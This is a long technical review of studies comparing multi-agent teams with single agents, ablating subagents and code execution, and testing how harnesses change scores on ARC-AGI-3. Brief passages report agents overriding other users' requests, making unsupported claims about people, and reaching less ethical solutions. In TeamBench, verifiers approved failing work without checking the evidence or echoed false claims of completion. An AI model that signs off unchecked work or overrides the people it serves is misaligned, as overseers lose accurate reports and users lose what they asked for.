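Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only the gain for Sol at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it would remain so after correcting for four tests. Each setup ran once, and the intervals come from a paired comparison across the 50 applications.

The money spent on the team could instead have gone into more reasoning by a single agent. At maximum effort, a single Sol agent scored 89.0%, about 4 points more than the medium-effort team, but it cost 1.6 times as much and took three times as long. The comparison lacks a single Sol agent that costs about $3.07, the same as the team. A straight line between the two single-agent results would put its score at about 83.5%. If each doubling of the cost adds the same number of points, it would score about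 85.3%. The team scored 84.9%, so its significant gain could be about what a single agent would achieve at the same cost.

Changing the model may be a better investment than either. A single Opus agent at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08, while the maximum-effort Sol team scored 90.4% for $8.54. Vals AI didn't test whether the difference in scores is significant, but the Opus agent cost less than half as much.

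For Opus, neither a team nor more effort made a significant difference. The single agent at medium effort was already less than 9 points below the highest possible score, and at maximum effort the interval for the team's effect runs from a small loss to an 8-point gain. A gain of 3.4 points might be real, but it would cost almost $100 more per application.

Most of the extra money went on rereading, because the harness resends the specification and all of a subagent's work so far with every model call. At maximum effort, the Opus subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent. A comparison that counts only thinking tokens, like Tran and Kiela's, omits this cost and therefore favors teams.

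### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the tasks differ. Teams gained most on Finance Agent, where several agents could start work at once, and lost most on PlanCraft, where each move depends on the last. Tran and Kiela's question chains are closer to PlanCraft. Web applications fall in between, because the database, interface and server code are separate pieces of work that have to fit together at the end. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models coding together did worse than one alone.

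Model strength matters too, but the evidence doesn't point to a single threshold. Vals AI found its only significant gain where the single agent was weakest, which is consistent with saturation. But that agent scored 77.6%, far above the 45% threshold. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Vals AI gives credit for partly working applications, while Kim and colleagues mostly counted completed tasks. Developers therefore can't apply the 45% threshold to another benchmark without first checking what its scores measure.

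A model's strength is also hard to separate from its skill at delegating. Sol's lead usually split the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead usually wrote down how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves. The older models in the other studies probably had much less training in leading subagents, and Kim and colleagues didn't tune their prompts for each design. Teams of current models may therefore do better against single agents than the older averages suggest, unless single agents have improved more.

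The choice of which resource to match can alone change whether a team or a single agent scores higher. Matching thinking tokens doesn't count the messages that agents read, and matching step limits doesn't account for some steps being much longer than others. The team usually still uses more total computation under either method, so a result in which it loses is more convincing than one in which it wins.

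By contrast, Anthropic reports that teams in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. A benchmark that scored only effectiveness would show only the improvement.

### What equal budgets leave out

Users may be willing to pay for extra tokens to get an answer sooner. In the Vals AI test, the maximum-effort Sol team finished in 28 minutes, compared with 38 for the single agent, with about the same score and 1.8 times the cost. At medium effort, the team saved only half a minute. Opus teams were slower than single agents because their waves of work ran one after another. Subagents therefore save time only if the lead runs them in parallel, and developers have to measure this for each model.

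Equal-budget comparisons also provide little evidence about work that is too large for one context. None of the questions in Tran and Kiela's study comes close to that size. In August 2026, Anthropic tried a much larger job, with 45 agents searching 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents had separate virtual machines but shared a forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. Anthropic compared them with many agents that searched in parallel without any contact.

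According to 冷眸, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws with about 27 million output tokens (roughly 100,000 per flaw), and the independent agents found 21 with about 6.5 million (roughly 310,000 per flaw). But about half of the 266 flaws were outside the core folders that Anthropic had told the independent agents to search. Within those folders, the two groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The coordinating agents' advantage may therefore have come from searching a wider area, which Anthropic could also have assigned to the independent agents.

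The two groups found only 12 flaws in common, so running both would have found more than running either alone. The coordinating agents also chose where to look, built tools and began to specialise without being told to. A single success rate on a fixed list of tasks would not measure these benefits, because the list already specifies where to look.

The agents in a team can also work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four simulated settings in which several users share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. With models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, the group did worse in all four when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled as the group grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. This comparison differs from the others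 because separate agents have to learn what the other users want, while a shared agent hears from everyone directly. Designating a leader and stating priorities clearly recovered some of the loss when agents shared a budget. For food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again.

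## Ablation studies of subagents and code execution

An ablation changes only one component of a system, whereas most comparisons of single agents with teams replace the whole design. If removing the component lowers the score, it was helping that system on those tasks. But the size of the drop depends on what else the system contains, so two sound experiments can measure very different effects for the same component.

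### Two components, four systems

In an invented example, a developer builds an agent that can run code and start subagents, then tests all four combinations on one benchmark.

| | Without subagents | With subagents | Gain from subagents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without code execution | 50% | 54% | 4 points |
| With code execution | 62% | 72% | 10 points |
| Gain from code execution | 12 points | 18 points | |

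Subagents add 4 points to the score of an agent that can't run code and 10 points to the score of one that can. Subagents and code execution together add 22 points, and there are two correct ways to divide that gain, depending on which is added first. If code execution is added first, it gets credit for 12 points and subagents for 10, whereas if subagents are added first, they get credit for 4 and code execution for 18.

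The 6-point difference is the *interaction* between the components:

interaction = both − code only − subagents only + neither = 72 − 62 − 54 + 50 = 6

An interaction like this is plausible because a subagent that can run code can use it to count the rows in its share of the data, while one without code has to count them by reading.

Many ablations remove one component at a time from the full system. Here that would credit subagents with 10 points and code with 18, a total of 28, although the full system gained only 22, because the method counts the interaction between them twice. Adding each component alone to the bare system gives 4 and 12, which leaves the interaction out. Averaging each component's gain over both orders of adding them gives 7 and 15, which add up to 22. This average, called the Shapley value, is a reasonable way to divide credit, but a developer who wants to know how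 far the score would fall without subagents still needs the 10-point figure.

Components can also substitute for each other. If code alone and subagents alone each scored 72%, the same as the full system, removing either one would not lower the score, and a reader might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Interactions are hard to measure because the errors of four scores combine. With the rates in the table, reducing the 95% margin of error to 6 points would take about 1,000 tasks if the four sets of results were independent, or about 400 if results on the same task had a correlation of 0.6.

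### What else a removal changes

Developers usually write their prompts for the full system. Suppose the prompt tells the lead agent to delegate long documents, and the experimenter removes the function that starts subagents. The lead agent then has no instructions for reading a long document itself, so part of the drop in score comes from a prompt that doesn't fit the reduced system. Removing subagents also removes the tokens they would have used. A single agent might have recovered some of the loss by using those tokens for a second attempt.

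An experimenter can ablate an agent by deleting it, substituting a weaker model, or keeping it and replacing its messages with irrelevant ones, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did in his placebo debate. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats dividing credit among agents as a cooperative game defined by which combinations of agents are compared, how the experimenter intervenes on an agent, and which outcome is measured. It shows that different interventions define different games. Deleting an agent, for example, isolates structural bottlenecks, where the rest of the workflow depends on that agent.

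Replacing a component with an uninformative version can isolate its effect more cleanly than removing it. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a model 40 logs of changes that three teams had made to a shared setting. The model had to name the current version, but each log lacked the last event, which could have been any of three. With a query tool that returned only notes the model could already see, it solved 13 of 40 tasks, about what guessing would achieve. With a matching tool that could read the missing event, it solved all 40. The model had a tool to call in both cases, so the gain came from the information. A planner and a verifier that shared the work without access to the missing event also solved 13.

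Before concluding that a component is useless, an experimenter has to check that it was working. Heng also added a guard to stop teams from exceeding a limit of 20 commands, but at first it made no difference because it was counting the wrong thing. Once it counted the right commands, runs over the limit on the budget task fell from five out of five to none.

### Recursive language models with and without sub-calls

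"Recursive Language Models" (Zhang et al., first published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026) provides one of the clearest tests of subagents in a system that runs code. Setting the recursion depth to zero removes the sub-calls that pass pieces of the prompt to other models, but keeps the REPL where the harness stores the prompt.

The researchers used four kinds of long task. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about a code repository. BrowseComp-Plus has questions that require facts from several of 1,000 supplied documents. OOLONG requires the system to classify and count almost every entry in a long list. OOLONG-Pairs requires the system to find all pairs of entries that meet some condition, so the work grows with the square of the list's length.

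| Task | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with REPL | GPT-5 with REPL and sub-calls | Qwen3-Coder alone | Qwen3-Coder with REPL | Qwen3-Coder with REPL and sub-calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 |
| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

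On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, the REPL accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Each BrowseComp-Plus question comes with at least 6 million tokens of documents, far more than either model can read at once, and the REPL lets a model search them with code. Adding sub-calls raised GPT-5's scores by 3 or 4 points but lowered both scores for Qwen3-Coder, a large open model from Alibaba.

On OOLONG, by contrast, GPT-5 did worse with the REPL than without it, and adding sub-calls to the REPL raised its score by 20 points. The task requires sorting entries by meaning, as with the free-text remarks in the ferry log, and without sub-calls the lead model has to rely on keyword rules.

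Extra spending probably does not explain the gain on OOLONG-Pairs, where GPT-5's average cost per task fell from $0.69 to $0.33 when sub-calls were available, partly because the sub-calls used the cheaper GPT-5-mini. On OOLONG, the cost rose only from $0.37 to $0.43. But costs varied widely between tasks, and OOLONG-Pairs has just 20 queries. OOLONG has 50 tasks, so its 20-point gain is only slightly larger than an unpaired margin of error of about 19 points.

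Zhang and colleagues did not test sub-calls without the stored prompt. The closest they came was CodeAct, an agent that runs code but reads the whole prompt into its context. GPT-5 in CodeAct scored 40.0 on OOLONG and 28.4 on OOLONG-Pairs with sub-calls, compared with 38.0 and 24.7 with a search tool instead. Sub-calls therefore seem to add about 2 to 4 points in CodeAct and 14 to 20 in the recursive system. The search tool makes the comparison imperfect, but such a large interaction is plausible because a program can't loop over a prompt that exists only in the model's context.

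The recursive system's advantage also shrinks against a stronger baseline. With the prompt in a file, GPT-5 in OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 64.0 on CodeQA, 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus and 52.0 on OOLONG. It did about as well as the recursive system on the first two tasks and nearly as well on the third, but scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs.

On OOLONG, adding examples of earlier runs to the system prompt greatly improved GPT-5's results as a recursive model, even when the examples came from an unrelated task. An ablation that tunes the prompt for only one version of the system could therefore easily mislead.

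### Deeper recursion

Letting subagents start their own subagents raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs from 58.0 at depth one to 65.5 at depth two and 76.0 at depth three. At depth two, Qwen3-Coder's score fell from 48.0 to 26.0 on OOLONG but rose by 23 points on BrowseComp-Plus. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's lower average at greater depths to its frequent syntax errors, which spread when subagents also write code.

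In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) reran the system in March with two other open models. He tested it on OOLONG and on S-NIAH, which hides a single fact in a long irrelevant text.

| Test and model | Model alone | Depth one | Depth two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S-NIAH, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| S-NIAH, Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
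| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH task by itself, 89.3 seconds at depth one and 344.5 seconds at depth two. Some of its answers were also not based on the text. For example, it once gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics when asked for the "magic numbers" in the passage.

Wang concludes that a second level of recursion makes models overthink. He has strong evidence that it takes more time, but weaker evidence that it lowers accuracy. He ran each condition once on 20 tasks, so DeepSeek's drop from 85% to 70% is a difference of three tasks, and the unpaired margin of error is about 25 points. The extra time also isn't a measure of extra computation, since DeepSeek used about 20,100 tokens at depth two, compared with about 25,200 at depth one.

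DeepSeek's apparent rise from 0% to 42.1% on OOLONG doesn't show that the recursive harness improved its reasoning. Wang reports in an appendix that, without the harness, DeepSeek had found the answers but buried them in long explanations, and the grader required a strict format. A formatting instruction might have closed or reversed the gap.

His OOLONG inputs were also much shorter, at 1,000 to 66,000 tokens compared with 131,000 in the original study. Kimi K2 could handle that length well without help, which left little room for the harness to improve results, and the harness added several new ways to fail. The original study's results with GPT-5 on longer inputs could still be correct.

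### Feedback from running code

A much larger ablation examines what an agent gains from seeing its code run. *Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reports 4,016 completed runs on 100 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The researchers created 16 configurations of one modular agent by switching its components on and off, and ran each configuration with three random seeds. Every run used DeepSeek-V3.2.

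In the standard version, a single agent wrote a program, ran it, read the errors and scores, and revised it, for up to ten rounds. It could also look up documentation and solutions to similar problems. The table gives the share of 75 past competitions in which each version would have won a medal.

| Version | Medal rate | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard single agent | 52.4% | |
| One round, no feedback | 18.7% | −33.7 points |
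| No retrieval | 41.2% | −11.2 points |
| Explorer, builder and evaluator agents | 44.1% | −8.3 points |
| Log of past experiments added | 53.8% | +1.4 points |
| Written plan added | 53.1% | +0.7 points |

Feedback had by far the largest effect. According to the paper's lay summary, feedback mostly protects against buggy first drafts. The gains fit that explanation, since going from one round to three added 19.7 points and the next seven rounds added 14.0.

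The effect was nearly the same on the other 25 competitions, which were open when the researchers ran the agents. In 13 of these, the data was too recent for the model to have seen in training. Removing feedback lowered the agent's average leaderboard position in those 13 by 34.4 percentile points, so memorized solutions can't explain the benefit of feedback.

The one-round agent also used fewer tokens than the standard agent, about a third as many according to one of the paper's tables and about an eighth according to another. A fairer test would let it write ten independent programs and submit the one with the best validation score. That would separate the benefit of reading error messages from the benefit of trying again. Because first drafts crash so often, the agent with feedback would probably still score higher, but by less than 33.7 points.

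The team lost to the single agent despite using 2.1 times as many tokens, which makes the result more convincing. It also trailed by about 9 points when both had only three or five rounds. The leaderboard percentiles understate the loss because they exclude runs without a valid submission, which made up 18.0% of the team's runs and 10.3% of the single agent's. Counting those runs as zero would widen the team's deficit on the 25 open competitions from 8.5 points to about 13.

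But part of the team's loss came from a fixable fault. In 12% of team runs, one agent saved its analysis under one filename and the next agent looked for another. In one such run, the builder spent two and a half hours repeating the exploration and missed a warning about unbalanced data. The team finished in the 41st percentile, while the single agent reached the 67th in the same competition. The study is good evidence against this team with this model, but weaker evidence against dividing work among agents in general.

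The smaller effects may also be unreliable. The paper lists two configurations with the same settings: ten rounds, retrieval, several agents, a log and a plan. One won medals in 43.1% of competitions and the other in 38.7%. Either the list omits a difference between them or runs of the same system can differ by 4.4 points. Variation that large would make it hard to trust the paper's finding that combining several agents, a log and a plan did 3.4 points worse than their separate effects predict. The effect of feedback is far too large for such variation to explain.

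### Different ways to run code

Agents can run code through several kinds of tools, and developers disagree about which is best. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared three sets of tools. The first was the agent's usual tools for reading, searching and editing files and running commands. The second had the command line (bash) and some file-browsing tools, but no special editing tools. The third had a single tool that ran Python or bash in a persistent session.

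The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent attempted 93 computation tasks and 100 SWE-bench tasks three times with each set of tools. The table compares the single code tool with the cheaper of the other two sets.

| Tasks and agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation, Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
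| Computation, Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% (not significant) |
| SWE-bench, Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% (not significant) |
| SWE-bench, Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

None of the differences in pass rate was significant. The choice of tools mostly changed the cost, in different directions for the two agents. On SWE-bench, Codex combined several operations in one script and kept the output short, while Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, which raised its output tokens by 40%.

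Every version could run code, so this experiment doesn't measure the value of code execution. It incidentally tests subagents, which are built into Claude Code's usual tools, because the single-tool version removed them without a measurable loss. This is weak evidence, since Yang and colleagues removed many other tools at the same time and the lead agent may rarely have delegated on such tasks.

Comparisons of token use need many runs. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared ordinary commands with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. On one software task, Codex's median input token count was 16 times as high with the protocol, while Claude Code's was 43% lower. Each median came from two to four completed runs, and the paper rightly calls the comparison inconclusive.

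### Planners and verifiers

Ablations of team roles have produced seemingly contradictory results. *TeamBench* (2026) uses file permissions to separate three roles. The planner reads the full specification but can't see the code. The executor writes the code from a short brief and the planner's messages. The verifier compares the result with the specification and signs it off.

Removing the verifier raised the mean partial score by 5.5 points on 155 tasks with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Verifiers' mistakes may explain this. In a separate experiment with models from three companies, verifiers approved 49.4% of the failing submissions on which they gave a verdict. They gave no verdict in another 942 cases, and counting those as rejections lowers the approval rate to 22.3%. Some verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it had finished.

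Heng reanalysed other runs released by the TeamBench team, which covered six models and 28 tasks, and got the opposite result. Removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points.

Both findings could be correct. Gemini 3 Flash was the worst verifier of the three models in the separate experiment, approving 77% of failing work, compared with 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Removing a bad verifier could help even if removing a better one would hurt. The measured outcomes also differ, and a verifier might turn some nearly finished work into full passes while lowering the average partial score.

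TeamBench's standard grader also complicates the results because it fails any run without a valid sign-off file, which single agents often don't write. Heng found that a full team passed 35.4% of tasks and a fully informed single agent 15.9%, but that the scores became 36.0% and 31.1% when a missing sign-off no longer counted as a failure, so this rule accounted for most of the team's lead. It may also explain some of the drop when the verifier is missing, because only the verifier has permission to write the file.

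Removing the planner lowered scores by 11 to 14 points in the same reanalysis. But the executor isn't allowed to read the full specification, so without the planner it also lacks most of the requirements. The drop reflects the missing requirements at least as much as the missing planning.

*TeamBench* also reports that teams gained 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where a single agent scored lowest and lost about 10 points on the fifth where it scored highest. It makes sense that teams help more on tasks where a single agent does poorly, but luck in the single agent's scores exaggerates the difference. It may have had the same effect on Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold.

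Role names can also be misleading. When only prompts assigned the roles, verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times, compared with 72 when permissions separated the roles. Pass rates hardly changed, at 42.7% and 40.5%. Removing the "verifier" from the prompt-only team would therefore partly mean removing a second programmer.

Heng compares a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, as a team and as a single agent with the same budget on three hard TeamBench tasks. The mean partial score was 0.820 for the team and 0.873 for the single agent. With 15 runs of each, this is at most weak evidence that better models haven't removed the problem.

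### Shared files and task lists

CooperBench tests whether agents can build two software features that work together. A pair passes only if both features' hidden tests succeed on the merged code. Its researchers removed five coordination features, one at a time, from a Codex-based team of a lead and a member. Every version attempted the same 50 pairs of software features.

| Version | Pairs passed | Change from full team |
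| --- | --- | --- |
| Full team | 31 | |
| No scratchpad (a space for sharing code) | 15 | −16 |
| No shared task list | 20 | −11 |
| No MCP | 30 | −1 |
| No automatic refresh | 30 | −1 |
| No protocol | 35 | +4 |
| Single agent | 24 | |
| Two agents with messages only | 13 | |
| Two agents with messages and a shared git repository | 28 | |

The scratchpad and the task list clearly mattered, because the team passed fewer pairs than a single agent when either was removed. The gain from removing the protocol and the full team's lead of seven pairs over the single agent could both easily be chance, since the unpaired margin of error is about nine pairs.

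Automatic refresh is a useful control. According to the report, it never runs with Codex, so removing it should have no effect. The score still changed by one pair, which gives a rough idea of how much a result can vary by chance.

The large drops can't be added together. The scratchpad and the task list appear to add 27 passed pairs in total, but the full team passed only 18 more than two agents that had only messages. The two features probably depend on each other, like code and subagents in the invented example.

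The scratchpad's value also depends on whether the team has a git repository, the usual way for programmers to share code. Git was switched off for the team, so removing the scratchpad left its agents with no good substitute. Two agents with git and messages passed 28 pairs without a scratchpad, so the scratchpad might be worth very little if the full team had git too. CooperBench lists that combination as a test still to do.

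### What a convincing ablation would include

To measure how much subagents and code execution each contribute to a system's performance, developers should test the system with both, with each alone, and with neither. Symbolica left out the run of Agentica with a REPL and no subagents. The harness should also fully block any ability that a test removes. An agent with a command line can still run programs after it loses its Python tool, and an agent that can run programs may be able to call a model from them.

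All four versions should have the same budget, equal to what the full system uses. The simpler agents should be free to use any remaining budget for longer reasoning or more attempts, with a fair rule for choosing among the attempts. The developers should also report how much of the budget each version used and how often it used each component. If the lead agent started subagents on only a tenth of the tasks, a large effect on those tasks could appear as a small effect on the total score.

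Each version also needs its own prompt. A practical rule is to allow each prompt the same number of revisions on separate development tasks. Replacing the subagents' reports with irrelevant messages, as a placebo, would help show whether the content of the reports mattered.

The whole procedure should cover at least two models, preferably from different companies. Sub-calls raised GPT-5's score on CodeQA by 4 points and lowered Qwen3-Coder's by 10, so testing only one of them would have suggested the wrong conclusion about the other. With 400 tasks, four versions and two models, the final test would take 3,200 attempts. At the roughly $5 per task that Symbolica reported for GPT-5.2, it would cost about $16,000, plus what the developers spend tuning the prompts.

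## One model in different harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

Replacing the whole harness while keeping the same model is a simpler experiment than an ablation. It shows how much of a score depends on the software around the model, but not which component mattered. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games, switching to a new harness has changed the same model's score by tens of points. The most closely matched of these comparisons involved no subagents.

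### The games and the score

The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), which also maintains ARC-AGI-2, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine the mechanics the player has met so far.

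The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions with that of people playing the game for the first time:

level score = min(1, human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count more toward a game's score, and the benchmark score is the average over games.

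Only moves in the game count as actions, not reasoning or tool calls. An agent can therefore write a program that simulates the game, try many plans in it, and play only the best one. This means a harness can improve its score by using more computation, so readers have to check the cost separately.

ARC Prize has described the human baseline in different ways. One passage of the technical report defines it as the second-lowest action count among ten players, while another passage and a later ARC Prize article use a median. A median is easier to match, so scores from different months may not be strictly comparable.

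The games come in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models, and another 55 private games for a competition. *Schema* (2026), a study of one ARC-AGI-3 harness, explains that outside researchers can't get the semi-private or private games, so they report results on the public ones.

It isn't clear whether the public games are easier or harder than the semi-private ones. The technical report calls them materially easier, but ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder. ARC Prize has released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, to show how little a public score proves by itself.

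### Agentica's 36%

Symbolica tested Agentica, its framework for REPL agents, on the day ARC-AGI-3 was released. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Agentica with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% on the 25 public games for $1,005. It passed 113 of 182 levels and finished seven games. The orchestrator leaves all play to subagents, which explore, act and return short summaries that keep its context small.

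Symbolica compared this result with Opus 4.6 alone, which scored 0.25% and cost $8,900. Its chart caption attributes both scores to the public set, but ARC Prize's technical report gives 0.25% as the score on the semi-private set. The two systems therefore played different games, and different numbers of them, which affects the cost comparison. If the $8,900 covers all 55 semi-private games, Opus alone cost about $162 per game and Agentica about $40. Opus alone would then have cost about four times as much per game, although its total cost was about nine times as high.

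The difference in game sets probably doesn't explain most of the gain. In a separate test by ARC Prize, Opus 4.6 without a harness scored 0% on a variant of the public game TR87, and Agentica scored 69% on TR87 itself. But Agentica's results were uneven, with scores above 65% on eight games and below 10% on another eight. With that much variation, the 95% margin around the 36.08% score would be about ±12 percentage points, even if the public games were a random sample of similar games.

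The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subagents either, because Agentica also gave Opus code execution, a different way to manage its context, and prompts written for this benchmark.

### The dispute over the prompts

Those prompts caused an argument on Hacker News. The user lairv started a thread about Symbolica's announcement, *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, and relayed the developers' claim that the harness wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and linked to the prompts in the released code. Others objected that Symbolica had tested on public games meant for development.

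A former Agentica developer defended the work, saying that the framework is general but any harness has to describe the tools for its application. He said this one was meant to let the agent play efficiently without telling it any solutions. Other defenders argued that ARC Prize bans custom harnesses to keep its leaderboard of models fair, and that the ban doesn't make such a harness illegitimate elsewhere.

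Developers can overfit a harness to particular games they have seen, or to ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by telling the agent what sort of rules to expect. Chollet objected to the second kind of overfitting. A test on hidden games would expose only the first, because general advice about ARC-AGI-3 would help on hidden games too.

Symbolica's published scores show no sign of the first kind. Outside researchers had three of the games before the release, and Symbolica had already solved them in early tests. Agentica averaged 34% on those three and 36% on the other 22. Three games are too few to be conclusive, but prior knowledge of them didn't produce the headline score.

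There is weak evidence that the benchmark-specific design mattered. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, to play the games with memory and code execution. According to *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, OpenClaw scored 5.2% in May for $2,912. If it ran a model comparable to Opus 4.6, memory and code execution were not enough to match Agentica's score.

### A harness on games its builders had not seen

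ARC Prize bases much of its case against custom harnesses on a test with researchers from Duke University. The Duke harness lets the model run Python code to search and transform the record of its past moves, so the model doesn't have to keep every grid in its context. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with this harness and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

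The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes this as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize similarly concludes that gains on familiar games don't carry over to new ones. But ARC Prize also says the researchers built the harness for three other games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) when they had no access to the rest of the public set, so both TR87 and BP35 were new to them.

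The Duke result shows that a harness can transfer to one new game and fail on another. Agentica had the same pattern, scoring 69% on TR87 and 0.2% on BP35. Because the two harnesses were built separately, the difference in scores probably comes from the games themselves rather than from which games the builders knew.

ARC Prize's competition provides broader evidence because it uses the 55 private games. Tufa Labs won the June milestone prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python in a REPL, then won the competition in December with 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). A system built specifically for ARC-AGI-3 can therefore do well on games its developers have never seen, although this is weak evidence of how it would do on other kinds of task.

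### Two context settings

In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that ARC Prize's official harness was holding its models back in two ways. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move from only its past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost its record of earlier moves.

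OpenAI changed the harness to keep the model's reasoning between moves and to replace deletion with *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

This comparison is cleaner than Symbolica's because both runs used the same model and the same games. OpenAI set its limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters, but it says token and character counts are nearly equal for text that is mostly grids. It published only the combined effect of the two settings, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

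OpenAI scored 38.3% without subagents, slightly higher than Agentica's 36.08% on the same public set. OpenAI's result shows that better memory alone can add 25 points, less than the roughly 36 points that Symbolica reported. It doesn't show that Agentica's subagents were useless, because the models differ. Those subagents were also partly a way to manage memory, since they kept raw game records out of the orchestrator's context.

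### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize itself ran the same kind of comparison on the semi-private games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The "provider adapter" uses the context features that the model's company designed. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

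| Reasoning effort | Score: standard → adapter | Gain (points) | Cost: standard → adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% → 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 → $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% → 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 → $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% → 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 → $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% → 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 → $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% → 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 → $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% → 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 → $17,300 |

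Neither harness gives Astra subagents, and ARC Prize leaves code execution off unless it states otherwise. The adapter's advantage therefore comes from what the model can retain. The commonly reported 37.2-point difference compares each harness at its best-scoring effort level. At equal effort, the difference ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points.

Extra spending can't explain the gain, because the adapter cost less at every effort level. A model that remembers its conclusions doesn't have to work them out again. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses (including public games), the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

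The harness also affects how much more reasoning improves the score. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort adds 27.5 points with the standard harness but only 1.9 with the adapter, partly because the score there is already close to 100%. An evaluator who had tested only the standard harness would have concluded that this model needs a lot of reasoning to play these games. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable because ARC Prize runs each condition once. For example, Astra scored 17.5% with a little reasoning and 35.2% with none, but it would be odd if a little reasoning really made it worse.

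Astra partly made up for the standard harness by taking very dense notes. In one game it recorded an ordered series of changes to two coloured mechanisms as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. Such notes preserve a plan well, but they evidently lost some of what the hidden reasoning preserved.

### Opus 5 with files and scripts

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness with a sandbox for running code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, fight, predict patrols, and check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats such results as the performance of a model plus its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

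*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the developers of the open-source toolkit Strands Agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level using the PRO-LONG design. This design has one agent and no subagents. The software around the agent writes the current grid to one file, adds every move to a log, and then starts the agent with a fresh context. The agent searches the log, writes and runs scripts, and saves a list of moves to a third file. The software plays those moves, records the results and starts the next round. Over 25 games, the agent wrote 734 scripts.

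Strands Agents compares its 99.95% with an official score of 30.16% for Opus 5, but the two scores again come from different sets of games. The official score is for the semi-private games. Strands Agents is an outside group and ran 25 games, so it must have used the public set. People had been studying and discussing the public games since March, which could have helped the model or the harness.

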